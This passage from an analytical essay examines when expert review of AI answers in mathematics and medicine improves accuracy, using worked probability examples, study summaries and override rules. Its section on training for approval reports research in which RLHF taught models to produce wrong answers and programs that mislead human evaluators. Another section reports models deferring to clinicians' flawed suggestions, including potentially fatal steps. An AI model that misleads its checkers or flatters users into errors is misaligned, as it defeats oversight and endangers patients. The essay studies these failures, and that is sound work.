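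An expert can check the steps of a proof only if she can follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The colleague was judging the writing, so the proof could still be correct.

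### The arithmetic of checking 20 steps

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and 90% of such arguments are sound. An unsound one has a single flaw, which the reviewer finds 60% of the time. She also has an independent 2% chance of objecting by mistake to each good step, and she rejects any argument she objects to.

She accepts a sound argument only if she makes no mistaken objection to any of its 20 steps. The chance of that is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so she rejects a third of sound arguments. In 1,000 arguments, she rejects 299 of the 900 sound ones and 73 of the 100 unsound ones. She rejects some of the unsound ones because she mistakenly objects to a good step. In total she misjudges 326 arguments, and she would have misjudged only 100 if she had accepted them all.

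Now suppose that each objection counts only if it passes a test, such as redoing the calculation or asking the reviewer for a case in which the step fails. If the test discards 19 of every 20 mistaken objections, only 0.1% of good steps draw an objection that survives. If it also keeps all valid objections, the reviewer now rejects about 2% of sound arguments and 61% of unsound ones.

| Good steps that draw a surviving objection | Steps | Sound arguments rejected, of 900 | Unsound arguments rejected, of 100 | Change in correct decisions |
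|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 299 | 73 | −226 |
| 0.36% | 20 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18 | 61 | +43 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 86 | 64 | −22 |

The break-even ratio is 9, as it is for any system that is right 90% of the time. The ratio of the two rejection rates is 2.2 without the test and 31 with it.

The test doesn't have to be perfect. If it also discarded half of the valid objections, review would still catch 31 unsound arguments and lose 18 sound ones. But it has to be stricter for longer arguments, which give the reviewer more chances to object by mistake. With 100 steps, a rate of 0.1% is already too high. (If her mistaken objections cluster, perhaps because she has misread a symbol that occurs in several steps, they fall on fewer arguments and do less harm.)

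### Why a flaw does not make the conclusion false

Bastounis and colleagues give an example of a true statement with a bad proof. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and concludes that the product cannot be negative. That factorization is wrong, and it would give −1 at *x* = 0. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is never negative in that range. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the bad proof in Lean, it instead returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

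A reviewer who treats a flawed argument as proof of the opposite conclusion can therefore lower accuracy even if her objections are good. Suppose the 1,000 arguments answer yes-or-no questions, and half of the 100 unsound ones reach the right answer anyway. Then 95% of the conclusions are right. With tested objections, the reviewer rejects 18 sound arguments and 61 unsound ones. If she reverses all 79 conclusions, she corrects about 30 wrong answers but makes about 48 right ones wrong, and accuracy falls to 93.2%.

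A valid objection shows only that the argument fails to support its conclusion. The reviewer can ask for a repair, which OpenAI provided for 14 of its manuscripts, or go back to what she would have believed without the argument. Unlike a mathematician, who can leave the question open for years, a physician often has to decide the same day. The system's record on similar cases may still favour its answer after its argument has failed.

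### How many flaws reviewers find

Assuming that experts find 60% of flaws may be optimistic. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* by adding nine major methodological errors to a paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine, or 29%. They found 2.71 and 3.0 in two later papers, and training made little difference.

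At a rate of 29%, the reviewer in the 20-step example would catch about 30 of the 100 unsound arguments if her objections were tested, and 18 sound arguments would still be lost. Journal reviewers may be somewhat better at rejecting bad papers than this suggests, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for the other seven. But a second reviewer may add less than hoped, because two reviewers are likely to overlap in what they find and miss. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed the same error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

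Reviewers can also use an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in an argument. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people who reviewed code with such a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

False reports of flaws were a serious problem when AI models reviewed scientific papers in 2025. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gave several models 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the flaws it reported matched a known error. Some of the other reported flaws may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but a reviewer who trusted every report would still have rejected many sound arguments.

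In 2026, Bastounis and colleagues used a much stronger critic, GPT-6 Astra. They told it that they suspected a mismatch between one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code, and asked it to locate any discrepancies. In under four minutes, it identified the equation, the file and the lines of code, and explained where the extra derivative came from. The mathematicians could check each point themselves. Because they had already chosen the lemma, the example doesn't show how well the model would have searched the whole paper.

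An AI's criticism is much less useful if it does not locate the flaw. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the October results. The model called the result "a serious hallucination" and recommended a complete expert audit. The quoted reply does not identify a faulty step, so a reviewer would have had to check the argument from the beginning.

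A critic can save an expert a lot of work even if most of its objections are mistaken. Suppose it finds 60% of the flaws in the 1,000 arguments above and objects to 2% of the good steps. It raises about 458 objections, of which 60 are valid. An expert who tests only these has to examine about 2% of the 20,000 steps. She needs to be able to recognize a valid objection when she sees it, which is often easier than finding the flaw herself. She will still miss the 40 flaws that the critic missed, unless she looks for them separately.

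### Explanations for a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually rests on several findings that each make it more or less likely. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps physicians review its diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 short case descriptions with images. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the first of five ranked possibilities, each with a short justification. The researchers left the model's errors in place.

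One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and more masses in her liver. The step-by-step version correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One of its steps, headed "Pathological Confirmation", was that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. But the case description includes no tissue test results, so nothing had been confirmed. A careful reviewer could object to that step but would still be wrong to reject the diagnosis.

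Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their counts of how often the radiologists departed from the model's diagnosis support a different account. The table gives separate ranges for cases in which the explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong.

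| What radiologists saw | Model right | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 70% | 6–9% |
| Five ranked possibilities | 65% | 2.5 points | 20–37% | 12–25% |

Radiologists shown the model's step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, no more than those shown little or no explanation. They did better partly because they rejected fewer right diagnoses, and partly because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it did not. Each rejection rate is based on only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the study could have missed a modest effect on error detection.

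Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the better diagnoses. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the group given reasoning still did better. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, that group had no significant advantage, though this left fewer cases on which the format could have mattered.

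A faulty explanation also did not make radiologists more suspicious of a correct diagnosis. In the step-by-step group, they accepted 94% of correct diagnoses with a faulty explanation and 91% of those with a sound one. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mainly by how well it fitted the case. The ranked list had the worst effect on error detection, even though it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, which discourages physicians from considering others.

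The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Given how often the step-by-step group rejected right and wrong diagnoses, this implies that they corrected at most about half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected.

### What an expert may know that the argument leaves out

An argument can be free of logical errors and still start from a false premise. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he had missed. Checking those solutions line by line would not have exposed the mistake, which was the claim that nobody had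 solved the problems before. Bloom could correct it immediately because he had labeled the problems "open" and knew what he meant by it.

Experts are also well placed to notice when an argument answers a different question from the one asked. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly ½. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that none has a real part above ⅞, which is a major advance if correct but leaves a wide strip in which zeros could lie. Some headlines did not clearly distinguish this claim from the full hypothesis. In medicine, every sentence in a model's answer could be true, but the answer might cite good evidence that a drug is safe for most adults when the physician asked about a patient with one kidney.

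Local facts can undermine an argument in the same way. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient for a dangerously low sodium level and calculates the dose correctly from a blood test. A nurse who remembers that the sample came from the arm with the drip knows that the drip fluid may have diluted it. She can tell that treatment should wait for a second sample without following the calculation.

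Researchers often know about failures that may not have been published anywhere a model could read, such as a colleague's failed attempt to reproduce a result or a promising method that broke down on a particular kind of problem. Failures in AI research can go unpublished too. According to Infobae, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Knowing where the model usually fails would help other mathematicians decide which of its proofs to read most carefully.

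Experts can use this knowledge only if they can see the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviewed it, according to the Hindustan Times. Until the committee releases the proof, other specialists can only accept the claim or withhold judgment.

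### Whether checking is easier than reaching the conclusion

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Formal proofs are an extreme case. The Riemann Hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, and computers checked the proof in a day. Step-by-step arguments are somewhat easier to check than to write, because the author must get every step right, while a reviewer only has to find one wrong step. Several reviewers can also divide the steps between them.

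Defenders of expert review can argue that overall judgments contain many parts that are easy to check. A physician can confirm that the liver masses are on the scan or that a cited guideline exists. In the experiments at Google DeepMind, people judged facts more accurately when they saw a system's search results and quotations without its verdict. This suggests that evidence can help people who would not have found it themselves. A single fact, such as a diluted blood sample, can also settle a case without anyone weighing the rest of the evidence.

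An overall judgment can be badly wrong even if no individual part looks wrong. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 100 before any tests, and a patient has ten findings that point to it. A model treats each finding as doubling the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the model calculates odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% probability of disease. If each finding actually multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the combined factor is about 58 and the probability is 37%.

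A reviewer checking the list would see ten real findings that all point toward the disease. She might think one or two were slightly overrated, but hardly enough to object. To see that the disease is more likely absent than present, she would have to estimate the strength of all ten findings accurately, which is the same skill the diagnosis required. The model may also have counted one fact twice, such as by treating a fever and a fast pulse as separate signs when the fever caused the fast pulse. Or it may have left out an eleventh finding that points away from the disease, which she could not discover by reading the list.

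Experts who lack the skill to find a flaw do not gain it by taking more time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed to diagnostic failures about as much as biased thinking did, so telling physicians to slow down and reflect is at best a partial remedy. The radiologists' results also suggest this, since a full explanation did not help them reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses.

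A physician reviewing an AI system's diagnosis can check the facts behind it more easily than she could have gathered them, but reviewing the diagnosis doesn't make it easier to decide how much those facts should count. If she usually weighs evidence less accurately than the system does, she has a better reason to override it when she disputes one of its facts than when she feels that the evidence as a whole supports a different diagnosis.

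## How exchanging arguments makes the expert and the system share errors

A physician who has read an AI system's argument for a diagnosis can no longer give a fully independent opinion of that diagnosis. On her own, she would have looked over the whole image, decided which features mattered and thought about what could cause them. After reading the argument, she may check only the features it lists. If the system missed something, she is more likely to miss it too, so her agreement is weaker evidence that the system is right.

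*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an AI system mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The written explanation said that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a standard warning sign. A reader who checks will see that the mole does look lopsided, and will have no reason to object unless they know that harmless moles of this type can be lopsided too. The researchers suggest that naming a feature can also change how people see an ambiguous image, so that after reading about an irregular border, they see one.

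These explanations came from GPT-4V, a model that can read images and is separate from the one that made the diagnoses. The researchers gave it each diagnosis and asked it to explain the reasons. They did not ask whether the diagnosis was right, so it explained wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

### How much an expert's agreement is worth

Suppose that 90% of sound arguments convince an expert, and so do 80% of unsound ones. To keep the example simple, let every sound argument support a right answer and every unsound one a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, learning that an argument convinced her multiplies the odds that its conclusion is right by

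0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

If the system is right 90% of the time, the expert's approval raises the odds that its answer is correct from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the probability from 90% to 91%. A hospital that counts her approval as a safety check therefore gains almost nothing from it.

The expert's opinion is much stronger evidence before she reads the system's argument. If she is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and her errors are still independent of the system's, her agreement multiplies the odds that the system is right by four.

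| What the hospital knows about her opinion | Odds that the system is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| She agreed before reading the argument | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| She disagreed before reading the argument | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| The argument convinced her | 10.1 to 1 | 91% |
| The argument did not convince her | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

Her objections are also weaker evidence. If she rejects every answer whose argument doesn't convince her, then in 100 cases she rejects 2 of the system's 10 errors and 9 of its 90 right answers, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 83%.

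If the expert writes down her own answer before reading the system's argument, the hospital can use both opinions. Suppose arguments convince her at the same rates whatever she thought at first. The odds that the system is right are then about 40 to 1 if she agreed from the start and the argument convinced her, but only 2.5 to 1 if she disagreed and the argument changed her mind. Someone who sees only her final approval can't tell these cases apart.

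Having more experts read the same argument adds little evidence that the system is right. If three independent experts agree with the system before reading its argument, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 64. If they read the argument first and react to it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and usually by less if the same arguments tend to convince all of them.

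### Whether the expert should answer first

Xu, Hu and colleagues also varied when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis. They had 153 primary care physicians name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see its diagnosis with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images or GPT-4V's written explanation. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start.

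*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The study's lead author adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw written explanations first.

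The figures in the December 2025 preprint are less conclusive. Among physicians who received written explanations, the researchers classed a share 19 percentage points higher as deferential when the AI came first. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher, so it could be due to chance. The other three formats showed no significant difference either. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

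The measure of deference also suits this task poorly. Xu, Hu and colleagues classed a physician as deferential if she was wrong on every image that the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images. Unaided, the physicians put the right diagnosis first on 11.5% of images. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still count as deferential 70% to 80% of the time.

The study's main finding about physicians is that wrong advice barely hurt them, but their low unaided accuracy meant they had few right answers to lose. They also made limited use of right advice. With the AI's help, their first choice was right on about a third of images, and the right diagnosis was among their three choices on about 60%. Their resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been part of a general reluctance to follow it.

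Seeing the AI's answer first need not lower experts' accuracy, even if it makes them defer more, because deferring to a more accurate system tends to help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's answer first. A better reason to have experts answer first is to preserve their independent opinion, which the hospital needs to know whether an override corrected an error or whether an approval is evidence that the AI was right.

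### Training a system to win approval

An expert's record of catching errors may also stop being a good guide when developers use reviewers' approval to improve the system. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which 60 are glaring and 40 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of glaring errors and 15% of subtle ones, so they catch 54 + 6 = 60 errors, a hit rate of 60%.

The developer then retrains the system until it no longer makes the 60 errors that reviewers caught. Six glaring errors and 34 subtle ones remain. If reviewers of the new system catch each type at the same rates as before, they will catch about 10 of the 40, or 26%. The rate is lower because retraining removed most of the errors that reviewers were good at catching.

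The same calculation works for any mix of errors. Let *d* be the chance that reviewers catch a particular error, so that the old hit rate *h* is the average of *d*. If each error survives training with probability 1 − *d*, then

new hit rate = *h* − Var(*d*) / (1 − *h*)

The hit rate stays the same only if all the errors were equally easy to catch. The more they differed, the more it falls.

The retrained system in the example is 96% accurate, so overriding it raises accuracy only if the hit rate is more than 24 times the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 3%, reviewers would have added 33 right answers per 1,000 cases to the old system's total, but they subtract about 18 from the new system's. A hospital that relied on the reviewers' record with the old system would expect them to catch 24 of the new system's 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

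Choosing between finished systems by how often reviewers accept their answers can favor the less accurate one. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and reviewers accept 40% of its errors, while another is right 88% of the time but is more convincing, so reviewers accept 80% of its errors. If reviewers accept 97% of right answers from either system, they accept 95% of all answers from the less accurate system and 91% from the more accurate one.

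Training for approval can also replace visible errors with convincing ones, without making the system more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in small language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce output that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs.

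Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge the model's output from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the full passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output from before and after training, on questions the model got wrong both times.

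| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward imitating judges of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward imitating chatbot users in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. On the programming task, the researchers designed the reward to match how people usually check a program, which is with two or three simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. The new programs were also harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so they had not become careless. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong output misled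 people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Their later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traces much of the result to faults in the setup. During training, the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The program that scored its arguments was given none of the passage. Training under these conditions could teach the model to sound right but could hardly make its answers more accurate.

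Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, so the older model may also have contributed to the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the model's input was also cut short, but only for about a third of the problems.

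Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that this incentive matters less when a model can get approval by being right. It probably matters most when a question is too hard for the model to answer and for the rater to check, because a convincing wrong answer is then the easiest way to get approval. An institution would also most want an expert's opinion on these questions.

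### AI that out-argues skilled people

Language models can be very persuasive even when nobody has trained them on the particular reviewers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who tried to change others' minds about British policy. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After a text conversation with a debater, people's agreement with the proposed policy was 8.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than after an unrelated chat. After a conversation with an AI system, it was another 4.6 points higher (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

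The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied what it would have written in their place.

The study measured how well arguments persuaded non-specialists on policy questions, which have no agreed answers. It therefore can't show how accurately experts review claims in their own field, or whether AI arguments for false conclusions convince them as often as arguments for true ones. The finding about length is still a reason for concern, because a physician with five minutes can check only a few of the claims in a long argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among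 people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

### When the system adopts the expert's error

Errors can also pass from the expert to the system. A physician might mention the diagnosis she suspects when she asks a language model for a diagnosis. If the model lists the same one, she may take this for a second opinion, although the model might not have listed it if she hadn't mentioned it.

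Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated such exchanges with 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. One list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. Another left it out, as an inexperienced clinician might.

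With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average. Part of this gain could come from copying, because the right diagnosis was on the list. With the flawed list, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The effect ranged from no loss for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Of the flawed next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs.

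The models in these tests may not have taken a position before they saw the clinician's. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues let each model choose a diagnosis first, then argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. A model that switches only for good reasons would switch often when it was wrong and rarely when it was right. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which a switch should raise the odds that the clinician was right.

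| Model | Switches when the clinician is right | Switches when the clinician is wrong | Factor by which switching moves the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

If a physician persuades GPT-4o to agree with her, its agreement is almost no evidence about whether she is right. Agreement from GPT-5 with extended reasoning is better evidence when it switches, but it also keeps nearly three quarters of its wrong diagnoses after being given a correct argument against them. A model's agreement can be weak evidence even when the model rarely changes its answer, as is the case with Qwen3.

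The clinicians in these exchanges were simulated, but Lopez and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on data from the earlier trial by Everett and colleagues, which had real physicians. GPT-4o's list contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when it was not given those diagnoses, and in 79.4% when it was. In that trial, the physicians who got a second opinion from an AI had pasted in their own answers first, so some of the agreement the trial reported may have come from the AI repeating those answers.

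When given the flawed list, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%. Adding a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning closed the gap, and the model still benefited from the expert's list. Another remedy is to get the model's analysis before telling it what the physician thinks. This is compatible with having the physician answer first, because each can answer before seeing the other's answer.

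### When more agreement means more accuracy

Experts and systems may also agree more after exchanging arguments because the arguments are good. If an AI system points to a fracture that a radiologist missed, she will agree with it, and both will be right. Preventing the exchange would have kept their errors independent but left the radiologist wrong. An institution therefore shouldn't treat a rise in agreement as a sign of harm.

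Overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The 90% accurate system and the 80% accurate reviewer, whose errors are independent, agree on 74 of 100 cases. The table shows two ways reading the system's arguments could change her answers. In the first, she gives in to the system in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. In the second, the arguments help her see who is right, so she drops 14 of her 18 mistaken objections and only 1 of her 8 correct ones.

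| | Cases on which they agree | Her accuracy | Right answers where the system is right (of 90) | Right answers where the system is wrong (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 74 | 80% | 72 | 8 |
| Gives in at random | 87 | 85% | 81 | 4 |
| Learns from the arguments | 89 | 93% | 86 | 7 |

Agreement and accuracy rise in both cases. The cases differ in how many of the system's wrong answers she still corrects, shown in the last column. When she gives in at random, that number halves, and she becomes more accurate only because she is copying a better source. When she learns from the arguments, she still corrects seven of the ten errors. Researchers need to report this number separately from overall accuracy, alongside the number of right answers the expert rejects.

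An overall figure can hide the difference, as it did in the skin-image study. Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, with an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
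| Diagnosis with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

People who read explanations followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their higher overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped them evaluate its diagnoses, and the difference between the two formats was not significant. Given how often people followed the AI in each case, explanations would raise overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, even though people would catch fewer of its errors. People with explanations were right on about 77% of the images, less often than the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

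Help from an AI does not always make people worse at correcting its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, seeing candidate answers kept people from offering nearly half of the corrections they could have made, but the raters at Google DeepMind who saw evidence without a verdict did no worse where the AI was wrong.

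## Rules for deciding when an override should stand

When an expert overrides an AI system, nobody yet knows whether she is correcting an error or introducing one. But an institution can decide beforehand which kinds of overrides to accept. The five rules below are based on the conditions under which review improves accuracy.

| Rule | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Record the expert's judgment before she sees the system's | She and the system make different errors |
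| Require her to name an error in the system's answer or a fact it lacked | She can tell the system's errors from its right answers |
| Send a disagreement that nobody can settle to a second expert who has seen neither answer | The experts and the system make different errors |
| Let her decide without giving a reason only on kinds of case where her record is better than the system's | She is stronger where the system fails |
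| Log every override with its outcome | All three, because the log shows whether they hold |

In the earlier example, the system is 90% accurate, the reviewer is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the reviewer is right in 8 of those. If the hospital asks her for a specific reason each time they disagree, a colleague checks it, and her reasons tend to be better when she is right, the results might look like this.

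| Her reason | Cases where she is right | Cases where the system is right | Whose answer counts | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up when checked | 4 | 1 | Hers | +3 |
| Nobody can settle it | 3 | 4 | A second expert's | +1.6 |
| None, or it fails the check | 1 | 13 | The system's | 0 |

The second expert is also 80% accurate, and his errors are independent of everyone else's. In the seven unsettled cases, he sides with her, on average, in 2.4 of the 3 where she is right and 0.8 of the 4 where she is wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94.6%.

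Sending him the last 14 cases too would correct 0.8 errors and introduce 2.6, because the system is right in 13 of those 14 and his opinion is right only 80% of the time. The hospital should therefore send him only some of the disagreements, unlike the tie-breaking experiments, in which a second person settled all of them.

Asking for a written reason can also bias reviewers toward accepting the system's answer. A tired reviewer may accept an answer she doubts because accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph. The hospital can reduce this bias by asking for a line of explanation whenever her first judgment differs from the system's, whichever answer she finally chooses. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County requires written justification for some overrides. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists this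 requirement among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. He is more positive about having people decide before they see an algorithm's suggestion, which improved results in some experiments.

To find the kinds of cases where its experts do better than the system, an institution can first test whether the experts use any relevant information that the system lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applied such a test to emergency physicians treating patients with acute bleeding in the gut, who also receive a standard risk score. Experts must pass this test to improve on an algorithm, but passing doesn't guarantee that they will.

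### When one error costs more than another

The rule that more than half of overrides on yes-or-no questions must be right treats all errors as equally bad. But when a pharmacist can block doses that a program recommends, allowing a wrong dose may kill a patient, while blocking a right one may only delay treatment by an hour.

Let *p* be the chance that the program's dose is wrong, *L* the cost of giving a wrong dose, and *B* the cost of blocking a right one. Assume for now that blocking a wrong dose costs nothing. Then

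expected cost of accepting = *p* · *L*

expected cost of blocking = (1 − *p*) · *B*

and blocking is cheaper if

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If giving a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as blocking a right one, the pharmacist should block any dose with more than a 1/51 chance, or just under 2%, of being wrong. She should therefore block a dose that she thinks is 95% likely to be right.

The break-even rule for a reviewer's hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f* changes in the same way. With *K* for the cost ratio *L*/*B*, her vetoes reduce expected loss if

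*h* / *f* > *a* / ((1 − *a*) · *K*).

| Cost ratio *K* | Chance of error that justifies a veto | Ratio of *h* to *f* needed with a 99% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.9 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 |

In the last row, the required ratio is below 1, so even blocking doses at random would slightly reduce expected loss. When errors are that harmful, a 99% accurate program is not accurate enough for anyone to follow its doses without separate confirmation.

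Suppose the program is 99% accurate, the pharmacist catches 50% of wrong doses and blocks 5% of right ones, and the cost ratio is 50. The results for 10,000 doses are as follows.

| | Wrong doses given | Right doses blocked | Decisions that were right | Loss, in blocked right doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 5,000 |
| With vetoes | 50 | 495 | 94.6% | 2,995 |

Her vetoes lower accuracy by more than four points but reduce the loss by 40%. With errors weighted this way, even a weak reviewer with a d′ of 1 would cut the loss by about 19% if she used the best criterion, although she could add almost nothing to accuracy.

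The institution has to set the cost ratio in advance. If reviewers choose it case by case, anyone who wants to override can justify doing so by imagining a bad enough outcome. The ratio must also account for the work that blocked doses cause. Here 545 doses would go back to a physician, and if that queue delays urgent treatment, the true ratio is lower than 50.

### A veto and a replacement need different thresholds

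The 2% threshold applies only if the patient is safe on the old dose. If the old dose is also somewhat dangerous, vetoing a wrong new dose might avoid only half of the harm. The threshold then rises to 1/26, or 3.8%, if a wrong new dose does 50 times as much harm as vetoing a correct one. If the old dose is as dangerous as the wrong new one, a veto isn't justified however likely the new dose is to be wrong.

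Now suppose that the pharmacist replaces the program's dose with her own, and nobody checks it. If the program was right, the patient gets a wrong dose because of her. If all wrong doses are equally harmful, the size of that harm cancels out, and replacement reduces expected loss only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the chance that her replacement for a wrong dose is right. If she always finds the right dose, the threshold is 50%. If she finds it four times in five, it is 56%. A pharmacist who thinks there is a 10% chance that the dose is wrong should therefore stop it, but should not substitute her own. Many institutions give their experts a single power to override, which treats these two decisions as one.

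For yes-or-no answers, the threshold can depend on the direction of the override. If missing a bleed is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, a radiologist should change "no bleeding" to "bleeding" once the chance of a bleed exceeds 2%. She should change "bleeding" to "no bleeding" only if she is more than 98% sure there is no bleed.

### Objections to judging review by average accuracy

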